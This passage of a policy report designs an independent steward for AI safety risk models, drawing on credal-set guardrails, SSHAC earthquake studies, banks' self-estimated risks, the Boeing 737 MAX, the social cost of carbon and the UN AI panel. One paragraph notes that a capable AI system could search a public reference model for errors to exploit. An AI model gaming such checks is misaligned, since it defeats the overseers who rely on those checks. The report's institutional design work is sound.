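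The second version does not need independent observations. It ranks the theories by weight and keeps each one that has at least a fraction α of the combined weight of itself and all the theories ranked above it. The bound is the highest risk among the theories it keeps. The pessimists have 0.1 of the total weight, so they stay if α is 0.05 and drop out if it is 0.2.

If α is less than δ times the true theory's initial weight, there is a probability of at least 1 − δ that the program will never discard the true theory. Suppose the steward wants a 95% chance of never wrongly discarding the pessimists. Then δ is 0.05, and α has to be just under 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005. At that setting, the pessimists would stay in the set until about 31 consecutive pump failures with a working sensor, which would take about 310 years.

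The researchers tried the method on a simulated ten-lever slot machine that exploded if a payout was too high. A program learned which levers paid best, while a guardrail blocked any pull that seemed too dangerous. With a very small α, the guardrail blocked almost every pull, so there were few explosions but little reward. With α close to 1, it blocked very little and explosions were frequent. At values in between, the guardrail performed much like one that simply averaged over the theories. The experiment gives little reason to prefer the cautious rule to a good average, at least in a small game where the program could list every theory.

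Both guarantees also require the true theory to start with nonzero weight. If a panel excludes the pessimists, it sets their theory's weight to zero, and Bayes' rule can never raise it. A steward therefore still needs a sensible rule for admitting theories.

### Whether one extreme model can block everything

Critics of worst-case rules object that a single alarming model could stop every project, and the arithmetic supports them. If a new camp proposed that the sensor is down in every pump failure, the worst-case risk at every plant of this kind would be 10⁻⁴, a hundred times the limit, and none could pass.

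Averaging offers little protection. If the optimists and moderates share the remaining weight two to one, the new camp needs only about 0.6% of the total weight to push the average above the limit. The median would stay below the limit, but only because minorities have little effect on it, even when they are right.

A better answer is to set conditions for admission. A temporary widening needs only a credible mechanism and some evidence, but a camp that wants a permanent place should also name an observation that would count against its model. The claim about every pump failure would be rejected, because any record of a pump failing while the alarm rang refutes it. The pessimists would be admitted, because engineers can describe how a flood or a power cut would disable both devices.

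A model with a definite mechanism also blocks fewer plants than it first seems to, because operators can arrange inspections to rule out shared power supplies and flood risks. The most troublesome models are vague ones, in which something unknown might disable the sensor. The industry-wide allowance of 0.7 percentage points already covers such causes, so nobody should be able to cite them against a particular plant.

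The objection therefore holds if anyone can add a theory to the credal set, but strict admission requirements make the set much harder to abuse. Bengio and colleagues still list excessive caution as an open problem, because some simple theories could fit any amount of data and still predict harm from harmless actions. People will have to judge some of these cases.

### Two earthquake studies that disagreed

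American nuclear regulators have dealt with such camps for decades. Early rules required designers to identify the largest credible earthquake near a plant and build for it. This was meant to be cautious, but nobody calculated how cautious it was. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), later studies found that the yearly chance of an earthquake shaking a plant more strongly than it was designed for varied by nearly a factor of 100 between plants. A worst-case rule can evidently give very uneven protection if each group of experts decides for itself what is credible.

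In the 1980s, two large studies calculated probabilities instead, for nuclear sites in the central and eastern United States. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory did one for the NRC, and the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which does research for electricity companies, did the other. Their average results differed significantly, and so did the opinions of the experts within each study (NRC, *Updated Implementation Guidelines for SSHAC Hazard Studies*, 2018).

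The two computer programs gave similar results when they received the same inputs, so the calculations did not cause the disagreement. The studies had collected their experts' opinions in different ways. The US Department of Energy's *Seismic Working Group Meeting Of March 11 1991* describes how each study modelled the way shaking weakens with distance. EPRI selected three models after holding a workshop, while Livermore used input from several experts. The department thought EPRI might have understated the uncertainty.

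Livermore had the opposite problem because one of its ground-motion experts, whom the study called AE5, chose a model that could dominate the highest estimates, much as the pessimists dominate the average for the pump. The laboratory therefore considered the mean a relatively poor basis for comparison. In a Livermore study of a site in Princeton, Savy recommended using the median for design. That reduced AE5's influence but did not establish whether AE5 was right.

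The NRC, the Department of Energy and EPRI then jointly sponsored the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC) to recommend a better procedure. Its seven members worked for four years and published their guidelines in *Recommendations for Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis* (Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues, 1997). According to a National Research Council review, the committee concluded that some serious discrepancies had arisen because competent specialists derived different inputs from the same or similar data. It therefore concentrated on how to work with experts more than on the mathematics of earthquake hazard.

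### How a SSHAC study works

A SSHAC study gives people separate roles. Resource experts present data impartially, including its weaknesses. Proponent experts argue for a particular model and answer challenges. Evaluators hear both, test the models where they can, and build a combined model of their own. Independent peer reviewers follow the work from the beginning and tell the evaluators what they have missed.

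An expert may change roles for part of a meeting, but has to announce the change. According to the NRC, this has worked well, and some evaluators who spoke as proponents pointed out weaknesses in their own models or proposed dropping them.

There are four levels of study. They have the same aim and differ in effort.

| Level | Who builds the combined model | Contact with outside experts | Peer reviewers |
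|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A team of about two | Little or none, because the team relies mostly on published work | At least two |
| 2 | A small team | The team contacts them individually | At least two, who also comment on a preliminary model |
| 3 | Teams of at least five, each of which agrees on one model | Workshops, where proponents face questions | Usually four to seven |
| 4 | Separate experts or small teams, whose models a facilitator combines | Workshops, as at Level 3 | Usually four to seven |

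A Level 3 study has at least three workshops. At the first workshop, the participants identify the important questions and the available data. At the second, the proponents of rival models debate them in front of the evaluators. The evaluators then build a preliminary model and calculate which of its assumptions affect the result most. At the third workshop, the reviewers question the evaluators about the model.

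The result is a logic tree, a diagram in which each branch is a possible model or value with a weight. For the pump, one fork might cover whether the two devices share a power supply, and another how often floods reach both. Multiplying the weights along a path gives the weight of that combination of assumptions. Each path is a complete and consistent model, which avoids the paradox that Dana, Emil and Farah ran into.

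At Level 4, each expert or team draws a separate tree, and the facilitator normally combines the trees with equal weights. The NRC has the same confidence in Levels 3 and 4. Owners of nuclear plants have come to prefer Level 3, which takes less work. After the Fukushima disaster of 2011, the NRC asked operators to reassess their earthquake hazards, and every American nuclear power plant now has a Level 3 study.

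The original guidelines told evaluators to represent the views that the wider "informed technical community" would hold if it had taken part in the study. Some people mistook this for a survey of opinion, so the NRC replaced the phrase in 2012. Evaluators must now represent the "center, body, and range of technically defensible interpretations", meaning a best estimate, the spread around it and the outer limits. They do not give a model more weight because it is popular.

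The guidelines also require evaluators to remove a model they find indefensible and document why. Evaluators may not keep it with a tiny weight to please its supporters. A steward should copy this rule, because even a tiny weight can decide a verdict, as it did for the plant with the average rule. The rule also helps minorities, because a panel that finds the pessimists' model defensible has to justify the weight it gives that model.

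Another practice helps keep experts from steering a study toward the answer they want. Early in the study, analysts can divide all the results by a reference value, so that the evaluators see which assumptions matter without seeing the actual hazard. A panel on the pump could work in the same way. If its members knew that the plant would pass with a weight of 6% for the pessimists and fail with 7%, some of them would find it hard to ignore the verdict when choosing the weight. They should settle on the weight before they see the limit or the verdict.

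When new evidence appears, a small Level 1 study first compares it with the existing model. The owner may then keep the model, revise one part or replace it with a new study at Level 3 or 4. A steward with limited money could therefore save the workshops for assumptions that affect hundreds of certificates.

### What critics say about SSHAC

The National Research Council, an American scientific advisory body, set up a panel to review the original guidelines. The panel recognised their strengths, and thought their most important message was that choosing experts carefully improves a study. But it objected that the report implied its method suited a wider range of facilities than was justified, and did not discuss the full range of alternatives. The panel also saw a possible conflict between the committee, which was trying to produce a general consensus method, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission,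 which wanted one fully prescribed procedure.

Later guidelines partly address this. They describe the simpler levels in detail and tell sponsors to consider the importance of the facility, the complexity of the science, public concern and the available money. The sponsor still ultimately chooses the level, though the NRC recommends involving the regulator.

The NRC acknowledges that no quantitative test can prove that a study's evaluators captured the right range of interpretations. Confidence in the study comes from its procedure and from the reviewers' closing letter confirming that the evaluators followed the procedure and justified their decisions. The reviewers do not have to agree with the model. A regulator may still reject a study that followed every step, though the NRC considers this very unlikely.

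This evidence shows that scientific camps can work together on a model that regulators use, but not that the resulting probabilities are correct. The method also needs enough qualified people who can put their own theories aside for months, and earthquake science is an established field with decades of shared data. The NRC says there is too little experience to write detailed instructions even for other natural hazards, such as tsunamis. A panel studying how people will respond to a new AI system might have little data and hardly any specialists without a theory of their own.

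### Agreeing on a test in advance

Camps can sometimes avoid adjudication by agreeing on an observation that would distinguish between their theories. Psychologists use the term "adversarial collaboration" for research that opponents design together. The opponents must commit to predictions before they see the results.

Waiting for pump failures would take over a century, so the camps should look for earlier links in the chain of causes. Suppose the pessimists believe that the pump and alarm share a power supply at 30% of plants, and the optimists believe that this is true at 1%. The steward picks 20 plants at random, and engineers trace the wiring. The camps agree on the consequences beforehand:

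- If the engineers find three or more shared supplies, the pessimists' figure stays in the model.
- If they find none or one, it comes out.
- If they find two, the engineers inspect another 20 plants.

The chance of finding three or more is 96% if the pessimists are right and about 0.1% if the optimists are right. If the pessimists are right, the chance of finding none or one is less than 1%. A few weeks of inspections could therefore do more to settle the dispute than a lifetime of accident records.

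The agreement has to be in writing and include the details that a losing camp would otherwise dispute. It should define a shared supply and specify how the steward picks the plants, what happens if an operator refuses entry, and which parameter will change and by how much. The inspections in this example would settle only the claim about wiring, so a flood risk that the pessimists had also included would stay in the model.

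A test of this kind works even if nobody changes their mind. The losing camp may keep believing its theory and collecting evidence for it, while the steward applies the rule that both camps signed. This is a considerable advantage over a debate, which succeeds only if somebody admits a mistake. The test also exposes disputes that aren't about facts, because a camp that can't name any result that would make it change the figure probably disagrees about values or scope.

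The steward is unlikely to have records that can distinguish between some theories. Bengio and colleagues give the example of one theory that predicts when harm occurs and another that predicts when somebody records it. As long as the operator records harm honestly, both theories fit the records equally well. If the operator starts to hide incidents, the records will favour the theory about recording, because it correctly predicts that those incidents will be missing. Testing these theories requires evidence from outside the operator's files, such as hospital admissions or an unannounced inspection.

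Until a test is finished, the higher figure should stay in the model, as it would during any other proposed narrowing. This gives the optimists and the operators a reason to help arrange the inspections quickly. The pessimists have a reason to delay them, so the agreement should include a deadline after which the steward can appoint the engineers and choose the plants without the pessimists.

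## Preventing capture by AI developers

Rules for settling scientific disputes work only if the people applying them are free to reach an answer a developer dislikes. Capture is control of the model, open or gradual, by a party with a stake in what it permits. It can happen without bribery or false data. For example, a plant may pass with a sensor figure of 0.9% and fail with 1.1%, and its operator may employ the only engineers who know enough to choose between the two.

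### Routes to influence and their warning signs

Developers can gain influence in several ways, and outsiders could look for signs of each if the steward published ordinary records.

| Route | How it could work for the pump | Sign an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the assumptions | Operators draft the component and leave out floods | Later corrections to operators' components mostly raise the risk |
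| Supplying the only data | Operators choose which incident reports to release | The component cites no records from hospitals, insurers or inspectors |
| Funding the steward | One company pays 40% of the fees | The largest payer's share of income, and whether it can stop paying |
| Employing the reviewers | A reviewer approves a component, then joins an operator | Reviewers' employers in the years before and after each decision |
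| Filling committees | Companies can send staff to every meeting, but universities can't | Attendance records that list consultants' clients |
| Shopping for a lenient certifier | An operator tries several certifiers until one approves | Withdrawn applications, and approvals concentrated at one certifier |

The direction of errors is a useful sign of bias because honest mistakes should overstate risk about as often as they understate it. Suppose the steward has corrected 12 errors in components that operators wrote, and 11 understated the risk. If both directions were equally likely, the chance of 11 or more understatements would be about 0.3%. But accidents draw attention to understated risks, so the steward should compare this record with corrections to components that others wrote.

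Shopping among certifiers can succeed even if every certifier is honest. If each certifier independently has a 10% chance of wrongly approving an unsafe plant, an operator that applies to five has a 41% chance of getting at least one approval. The EPA's central clearinghouse reduces this problem for air-quality models by reviewing what its regional offices want to accept. A steward with several certifiers would need a public register of all applications, including those that operators withdrew before a decision.

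A component with several of these signs deserves a closer review, though none of the signs proves capture. For example, a committee may contain many employees of operators because most pump engineers work for operators.

### Banks that estimated their own risks

The strongest measured case comes from banking. Regulators require banks to fund part of their lending with shareholders' money, called capital, which absorbs losses when borrowers fail to repay. Under the Basel II rules, which Germany introduced in 2007, a bank could use its own models to estimate the probability that each borrower would default within a year. Higher estimates required more capital, so the bank had a reason to prefer low ones. Supervisors had to approve each model, and the bank had to show it had used the model internally for at least three years.

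*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) compared these estimates with the defaults that followed, using the German central bank's records of loans of at least €1.5 million from 2008 to 2012. Only 45 of the 1,603 banks chose to use their own models, but these were the largest banks and made about half of the loans.

The study relies on the fact that supervisors approved the models one portfolio at a time, over several years. During that period, the same bank reported estimates for two groups of loans, but its estimates determined the required capital for only one of them.

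| Average for loans at the 45 banks | Estimate determined capital | Estimate did not yet determine capital |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted default rate | 1.8% | 2.6% |
| Actual default rate | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| Interest rate | 8.8% | 7.9% |

The banks slightly overestimated the chance of default when the estimate did not affect their required capital, and greatly underestimated it when it did. The two groups of loans might have involved different kinds of borrowers, so Behn and colleagues also looked at firms that borrowed from two of these banks at once. For the same firm in the same year, the estimated chance of default was 22% to 29% lower at the bank where it determined required capital. For a typical loan, correcting an error of that size would raise the required capital by 12.5% to 17.5%.

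The bias was largest where it saved banks the most money. The capital formula is steepest for very safe borrowers, so a small cut in their estimated risk greatly reduces the capital a bank must hold. In the quarter of loans with the lowest estimates, banks predicted that 0.06% would default, and 0.53% did. In the quarter with the highest estimates, the actual default rate was only 1.2 times the predicted rate. Banks with less capital to spare also reported lower risk estimates for the same firm than better-capitalised banks did. Behn and colleagues calculate that using actual default rates would have required another €34.7 billion of capital in total, or 76% more for the unsecured part of these loans.

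Supervisors had little chance of noticing the bias. They examined the models one at a time, which gave them fewer loans to compare, and they did not see interest rates. The banks charged higher rates on the loans they reported as safer, which suggests that they knew about the risk. The bias came mainly from new loans, and estimates for existing loans did not fall significantly when a new model took effect, so a supervisor watching for sudden changes in old estimates would not have detected it.

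Some of this may have a more innocent explanation. A firm may borrow from whichever bank has the most optimistic model of it. The loans a bank wins will then be riskier than it thinks, even if its model is right on average. The same would happen if pump operators chose among honest certifiers. Behn and colleagues do not allege fraud, and they say their results fit a naive supervisor as well as a captured one. But they cite three other papers with similar findings in different settings. Whatever the motive, official approval and annual checks did not remove the bias.

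A steward could make a comparison like the one with interest rates by checking certificates against what operators pay for insurance. If a certificate puts the chance of a £50 million accident at 10⁻⁷ per year, the expected loss is £5 per year. If the operator pays £5,000 a year to insure against that accident alone, the insurer or the operator seems to think it is far more likely. Premiums also cover the insurer's costs, profit and a margin for uncertainty, but a premium 1,000 times the expected loss would need an explanation.

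### The Basel output floor

Bank regulators have since limited how much a bank can gain from its own models. The later Basel III rules, as summarised by the financial research firm Finadium, set an output floor for risk-weighted assets, which are a bank's loans and other assets scaled by risk. The total from a bank's own models cannot be lower than 72.5% of the total from the regulators' standard method. If the standard method gives 100 and the bank's model gives 60, the bank must use 72.5. With a capital requirement of 8%, this raises the capital it must hold from 4.8 to 5.8.

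The floor does not require anyone to prove that the bank's model is wrong. It also gives the bank no reason to make the model more optimistic, since a bank at 60 gains nothing by lowering its model's figure to 50. The disadvantage is that a bank whose true figure is 60 has to hold more capital than it needs.

Because the floor applies to a bank's total, it can fail to constrain a single very optimistic model. Suppose a bank has two portfolios, and the standard method gives 100 for each. The floor for the total is 145. If the bank's models give 50 and 100, the total is 150 and the floor has no effect, even though the figure for one portfolio is half the standard one.

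Banks and regulators fought over the percentage. According to Euromoney's *Banks breathe a little sigh of relief as Basel III is completed*, disagreement about the floor delayed the agreement by a year. The final figure of 72.5% was halfway between the 70% and 75% that the market had expected, which looks more like a compromise than a measurement. Countries can also weaken the floor when they write it into their own rules. Forvis Mazars' *Basel III* reports that new American proposals do not apply the floor to market risk (the risk of losses from changing prices), for which banks may still use their own models.

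### A floor for safety certificates

A steward could let developers write their own components but limit how far these can lower the calculated risk. The limit would depend on a public reference model that developers do not control. If d is the risk under the developer's model, r the risk under the reference model and f the floor, the certificate would have to use

the larger of d and f × r.

Suppose the pump's yearly risk is 10⁻⁷ under the operator's model and 10⁻⁵ under the reference model. With a floor of 72.5% of the reference figure, the certificate must use at least 7.25 × 10⁻⁶, and the plant fails. The operator's model could change the verdict only if the reference risk were between 10⁻⁶ and about 1.38 × 10⁻⁶, because the plant already passes under the reference model below that range and fails regardless of the operator's model above it.

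A floor of 10% would give the operator's model too much influence. The certificate would use 10⁻⁶, which is exactly the limit, and the plant would open without anyone tracing its cables. Estimates of rare accidents can differ by a factor of 100, so a percentage that suits the smaller differences in bank lending will not suit the pump. In the German data, the average risk weight was 49% for loans under the banks' models and 62% for loans under the standard method.

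The pump's authorship rule already sets a better kind of minimum. Because of the fixed allowance for unidentified shared causes, no one can claim a yearly risk below 7 × 10⁻⁷ for a plant of this kind, and the reason for that figure is stated. A steward could set similar minimums for other components and require evidence from an independent inspector for any reduction down to the minimum.

The comparison with banking fails in other ways. Capital pays for losses after a model turns out to be wrong, but a higher risk figure on a certificate makes the pump safer only if it leads to a refusal or a repair. A bank can also offset a bad loan with good ones, but a safe plant elsewhere does not protect people living near a dangerous one, so a safety floor would have to apply to each certificate separately.

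The greatest difference is in the data. The German banks had tens of thousands of loans each year, and more than 2% of them defaulted, so researchers could measure an average error of less than one percentage point. Nobody could check a floor for the pump this way within a human lifetime. Finally, regulators already had a standard method for loans when banks began to use their own models. For a new kind of AI system, the steward would have to build the reference model first, possibly from the developer's data.

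### Pilot response in the Boeing 737 MAX

A company can also benefit from an assumption that its regulator has already accepted. The larger engines Boeing fitted to the 737 MAX tended to push the aircraft's nose up in some conditions, so Boeing added software called MCAS to push the nose down automatically. MCAS acted on a reading from one of two sensors that measure the angle at which air meets the aircraft. In October 2018 and March 2019, faulty readings activated MCAS repeatedly, and two aircraft crashed, killing all 346 people on board.

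When Boeing assessed what would happen if MCAS activated by mistake, it assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and correct it immediately, according to *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the NTSB, the American agency that investigates air accidents. Boeing therefore classified the hazard as "major", which brings less demanding safety requirements than "hazardous" or "catastrophic". The assumption was consistent with guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft, and Boeing used it for all its models.

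Boeing tested the hazard in a simulator by moving the aircraft's stabiliser directly, as MCAS would have done, but did not simulate the sensor failure that could cause the hazard. The pilots in the test therefore did not face the shaking control column or the speed and altitude warnings that a false sensor reading also produces. Real crews faced all of these at once. The NTSB compared the two accident flights with an earlier flight that had the same fault, and found that the three crews responded in different ways, none of them as Boeing had assumed.

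Boeing had contrary evidence. In a simulator, one of its test pilots took more than 10 seconds to respond to an MCAS activation and judged the result catastrophic. Federal guidelines assumed a response within four seconds. Boeing did not tell the FAA or its customers, and was not required to, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020).

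The FAA also authorised some Boeing employees to check on its behalf that designs met its rules. In 2013, one of them agreed to a plan to describe MCAS as part of an existing system, which would avoid stricter certification and more pilot training. In 2016, one of them raised concerns inside Boeing about faulty sensor data and repeated activation of MCAS, but did not pass them on to the FAA. The committee also found cases in which FAA managers had overruled their own technical experts and sided with Boeing.

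The committee's Democratic staff, who wrote its report, blame "regulatory capture". The NTSB does not make that accusation in its report. Boeing and the FAA have both suggested that the certification complied with the rules. That may be true, but it would not reassure a steward, because it would mean that a company could follow the official procedure and still certify a dangerous aircraft. Delegation did not create the assumption about pilots, but it meant that some of the people best placed to challenge that assumption worked for Boeing.

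The pump example contains a similar assumption, which is that staff always hear a working alarm and step in. Suppose the sensor is down in 0.8% of pump failures, as at the plant that passed its inspections, and staff miss a share q of the alarms that do sound. The yearly risk is

10⁻⁴ × (0.008 + 0.992 × q).

The plant stays within its limit only if staff miss no more than about one alarm in 500. If they miss one in 50, the risk is about 2.8 × 10⁻⁶, nearly three times the limit. None of the work on cables and floods would reveal this. The steward should therefore test how ordinary night staff respond when they don't expect a drill and every other alarm that a flood or power cut would trigger is sounding. It should also require operators to report each failed test of an assumption in the model, whoever ran the test.

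### What developers know

The history of MCAS also supports involving industry, because Boeing staff noticed the danger years before the crashes. The FAA needed what they knew and had no reliable way to get it. German banks also had useful knowledge. Behn and colleagues found that models that supervisors had approved were slightly better than those awaiting approval at identifying which borrowers would default, even though they underestimated the overall level of risk. A steward could likewise trust an operator's account of which valves fail most often while doubting the operator's estimate of how often valves fail.

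AI developers have internal tests, incident logs and detailed knowledge of how they trained their systems. A committee without developers might write a component of the world model about a system that nobody uses any more. It might also set requirements that no developer can meet, or that are easy to meet without improving safety.

The roles in SSHAC earthquake studies offer a sensible compromise. Developers' employees could serve as resource experts and proponents, but not as evaluators or peer reviewers. The steward could then use their knowledge without letting them make the decision.

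Europe faces the same choice in CEN-CENELEC JTC 21, the committee working on standards for the AI Act, and in the drafting of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The obvious check on such bodies is to count company seats, but the count depends on who is treated as a company representative. Suppose eight of a committee's 20 members work for developers and five are consultants, four of whom have developers as clients. Developers hold 40% of the seats if only their employees count, and 60% if those four consultants are included.

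Even an accurate count of each company's seats is a poor measure of influence, because a few well-prepared members can write most of a text. Publishing successive drafts and recording who proposed each change would be more informative. For a world model, software could also show whether each change removed possibilities or added them. A company with one seat would have had more influence over safety than a company with half the seats if it wrote every accepted change that removed possibilities.

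### Comparing the remedies

The remedies differ a good deal in cost, and the evidence for most of them is indirect.

| Remedy | Cost | Evidence | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levy in place of direct fees | Low, but may need legislation | Reasoning about incentives | Developers can lobby whoever sets the levy |
| Random assignment of reviewers | Low, if enough reviewers are qualified | The arithmetic of repeated applications | No help if all the reviewers depend on the same companies |
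| Conflict-of-interest rules | Loss of some experts | Company staff acting for the FAA | Former employees may keep old loyalties |
| Published dissents | Low, plus legal protection for dissenters | Concerns about MCAS that stayed inside Boeing | Fear of retaliation |
| Independent reference models | High and permanent | Less bias for German firms with outside credit ratings | Developers adapt to the reference model |

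A levy would charge every operator according to the number of systems it runs, whether or not the steward approves its applications. A company running 40% of the systems would still provide 40% of the steward's income, but after a refusal it could not withhold that money or take it to a more lenient body. The legislature could still cut the steward's budget, as the history of Florida's public hurricane model suggests, so the law should fix the levy for several years at a time.

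To discourage operators from shopping for a lenient certifier, the steward could pick one at random and make its decision binding on the others. This would lower the unsafe plant's chance of approval from 41% to 10%. Operators should be able to reapply after making repairs, but the new certifier should see the earlier refusal. The steward could also assign component reviewers at random within each specialty.

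Conflict-of-interest rules can leave too few reviewers when few people understand the subject. Suppose 40 specialists could review a component. If 25 work for developers and another eight did so in the past two years, a two-year waiting period leaves seven eligible. Seven may be enough for the most important decisions, if the other 33 can still give evidence, but not for reviewing every component. The steward might therefore have to train its own specialists and pay them well enough to stay.

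Published dissents would have been particularly useful at the FAA. If its technical experts had been able to publish a short objection whenever a manager overruled them, outsiders could have counted these cases and seen which company benefited. But experts must feel safe objecting. In a draft survey of FAA safety staff described by the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, 49% of respondents believed the agency would not address safety concerns, and 34% gave fear of retribution as one reason employees don't report them. A steward should therefore let reviewers file dissents without their manager's permission and protect them from dismissal for doing so.

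Independent reference models do the most to limit biased assumptions, but the evidence for them is thin. Behn and colleagues found that banks' estimates were less biased for firms with a credit rating from an outside agency. They suggest that supervisors could use these ratings to spot implausible estimates. But only 0.1% of the firms had such a rating, and the study does not report the detailed results.

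The same researchers doubt that models written by supervisors would have solved the problem, because banks would have changed their behaviour to suit those models too. This is a serious objection for AI safety, where a capable system could search a public reference model for errors. It is a reason to keep revising the reference model and to inspect real plants, but not to use the developer's model instead. A developer can put mistakes into its own model deliberately, but to exploit a public model it must find a mistake that others can also find and correct.

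Supervising private models is also expensive. In 2017 the European Central Bank began a review of banks' internal models that involved more than 200 on-site examinations and about 100 staff. A new steward could start with the cheap measures: a register of applications, random assignment, published dissents and a duty to report failed tests. It could then build reference models for the few components that the most certificates depend on.

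## Preventing capture by states and deciding what is published

Levies, random assignment and published dissents can restrain a company because the law backs them, but a government can change the law. The government may also want a particular verdict, perhaps because a state-owned company runs the pumps, or because its army wants an AI system that would not pass the gate.

Some ways for a state to gain control look like ordinary administration. A minister can appoint sympathetic authors or leave seats empty, as happened on Florida's hurricane commission. A legislature can cut the steward's budget until nobody has time to update the flood component. These steps influence what the model will contain in five years without directly changing it.

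A government can also capture the model in quicker ways. It can order the steward to enter 1% for the sensor instead of 10%. It can classify the component about power supplies, so that outsiders no longer see the figure. Or it can copy the whole model, put the copy under a national agency and require domestic operators to use it.

Long, staggered terms for panel members, appointments divided among several bodies and income from a levy would all slow a government that tried to capture the institution. They wouldn't stop a determined legislature, and perhaps they shouldn't, but they would force it to act openly. American climate policy shows what can happen when an official number lacks most of these protections.

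### The price of a tonne of carbon dioxide

The social cost of carbon is an estimate, in dollars, of the harm done by emitting one more tonne of carbon dioxide, including lost crops and flood damage. American agencies have used such estimates since 2008 to compare a rule's benefits with its costs, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2025). An interagency working group later gave the agencies a common set of estimates.

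| Period | Value per tonne | Whose damage counts | Discount rate | Scientific models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2017 | $50 | Everyone's | 3% | Original |
| From 2017 | $7, or about $1 at the higher rate | Damage in the United States | 3% and 7% | Unchanged |
| From 2021 | The earlier $50, restored as a stopgap | Everyone's | 3% | Unchanged |
| From 2023 | $190 | Everyone's | 2% | New |
| From 2025 | None, unless a statute plainly requires one | | | |

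The $50 and $7 figures come from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies. They are for a tonne emitted in 2020, in 2018 dollars. The $190 figure is in slightly later dollars, so the comparison is approximate.

The discount rate determines how much future damage counts today. Damage of $1,000 in a hundred years is worth $138 now at a rate of 2%, $52 at 3% and about $1 at 7%. Choosing between rates that look similar can therefore matter more than a decade of climate research.

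GAO found that the first Trump administration lowered the federal estimate of the social cost of carbon in 2017 while using the same economic models. The administration stopped counting damage abroad and replaced discount rates of 2.5%, 3% and 5% with 3% and 7%. The $50 and $7 estimates both use a 3% rate, so the sevenfold drop between them comes entirely from excluding damage abroad. Using the 7% rate lowers the estimate by roughly another factor of seven, to the bottom of the $1 to $7 range that the economist Greenstone (2019) described to Congress.

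In 2021 the Biden administration set up a new interagency group and returned to the earlier global estimates. The Environmental Protection Agency published its $190 estimate in 2023. This time the science did change, because the agency used newer models of climate damage, but it also lowered the central discount rate. Readers who saw only the two totals could not tell how much of the increase came from research. The agency also published values at other discount rates, which helps readers separate the two effects.

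The second Trump administration went further than changing parameters. Trump disbanded the interagency group by executive order on his first day in office. In April 2025, *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94* (Vought, 2025) revoked the 2023 guidance on discount rates for federal programmes and reinstated the 1992 version, effective immediately. In May, Jeffrey Clark, the acting head of the White House's regulatory office, told agencies to stop putting a price on climate damage unless their governing statutes plainly required it. He expected such cases to be "zero to none" (Chemnick, 2025, *White House bars agencies from using social cost of carbon*).

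Suppose a rule would cost $100 million and prevent 5 million tonnes of emissions, with no other effects. The benefit is $250 million at $50 per tonne, $35 million at $7, $5 million at $1 and $950 million at $190. As the price per tonne changes between 2016 and 2023, the rule passes, fails, passes and passes again. After 2025 it fails, because leaving the damage out has the same effect on the total as pricing it at zero, although nobody has estimated it at zero.

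Neglect, as well as orders, affected the estimates. In 2017 the National Academies, which advise the government on science, recommended ways to improve them. A few years later, GAO found that the government had no plans to address the recommendations, and Quartz reported that no agency was responsible for doing so. If no one is responsible for maintaining a model, it can go out of date even when nobody changes the scientists' figures.

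### Which choices belong to an elected government

A simplified formula shows where science ends and policy begins. Let Dᵢ(t) be the damage in country i, t years from now, from one extra tonne. The social cost is then

the sum, over every country i in G and every year t, of Dᵢ(t) / (1 + r)ᵗ,

where G is the set of countries that count and r is the discount rate. Scientists and economists estimate D. The choice of G depends on what a government owes to foreigners, and the choice of r depends largely on what it owes to people who are not yet born.

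Elected governments have a good claim to make those two choices. The Congressional Research Service, in *Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases: Issues for Congress*, reports that there is no consensus on the right discount rate, and that market rates don't capture preferences between generations. A committee that permanently fixed the rate at 3% would be settling a moral question for voters who never chose it. Clark (2025), in *Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154*, repeats Trump's complaint about "the absence of a foundation in legislation". This is a fair objection, whatever one thinks of the policy, because the number could determine whether expensive rules went ahead and had changed with each new president.

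But the same sentence also includes the charge that the estimates have logical deficiencies and a poor basis in empirical science. That charge is about D, and winning an election does not make it true. Some critics of the 2017 values also made factual objections. The magazine Resources argued that a 7% rate was inconsistent with the output of the underlying models, and that the domestic figure ignored both the spread of damage between regions and the way one country's restraint can encourage others. If that is right, the 2017 values were too low even for a government that cared only about harm to Americans.

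An election also represents only the people who can vote in it. Suppose the pump stands near a border, its yearly risk of killing someone is 10⁻⁵, and nine in ten of the possible victims live on the other side. A government that counts only its own residents calculates a risk of 10⁻⁶, and the plant passes. The people across the border had no vote, and their own government may reasonably refuse to recognise the certificate.

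A steward could keep a short public list of value parameters, such as the limit on risk, whose harm counts and how much the future matters. A government could change these by a signed order that states the old value, the new one, the legal authority and the number of plants whose verdict changes. The steward would publish results under both values for a year or so. The steward would refuse an order to enter 1% for the sensor, because that figure is a claim about wiring and floods, which has to go through the slow route with evidence.

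If the law lets the government insist on a figure, the steward should enter it with the label "set by order" and print that label on every certificate that depends on the figure. Courts, insurers and foreign regulators could then decide how much to trust the certificate. Labeling is a weaker protection than a veto, but it prevents a political decision from being mistaken for a measurement.

### The United Nations panel

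An international steward would be harder for any one government to control. The closest existing body is the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the UN General Assembly created in August 2025. It assesses research on the opportunities, risks and effects of AI, and its annual reports must be relevant to policy but not prescribe it.

The UN Secretary-General recommended 40 members for the artificial intelligence panel from more than 2,600 candidates, and the General Assembly appointed them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The American delegate called the panel a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*. Ukraine supported the panel but objected to the Russian nominee, who it said had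 close links to Russian institutions, including a management role at a state-owned bank. Britain asked the members to agree on and publish procedures for using evidence and handling disagreements. China wanted the panel to prioritize helping developing countries build their own capacity.

The members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI work in a personal capacity and have promised not to take instructions from any government. Two are from the United States and two from China. They first met in March 2026 and held more than 60 online meetings and a three-day session in person before publishing the *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) in July. The panel's staff come partly from UN bodies, but those who help with drafting answer to the panel on content, which is a sensible arrangement for a steward to copy.

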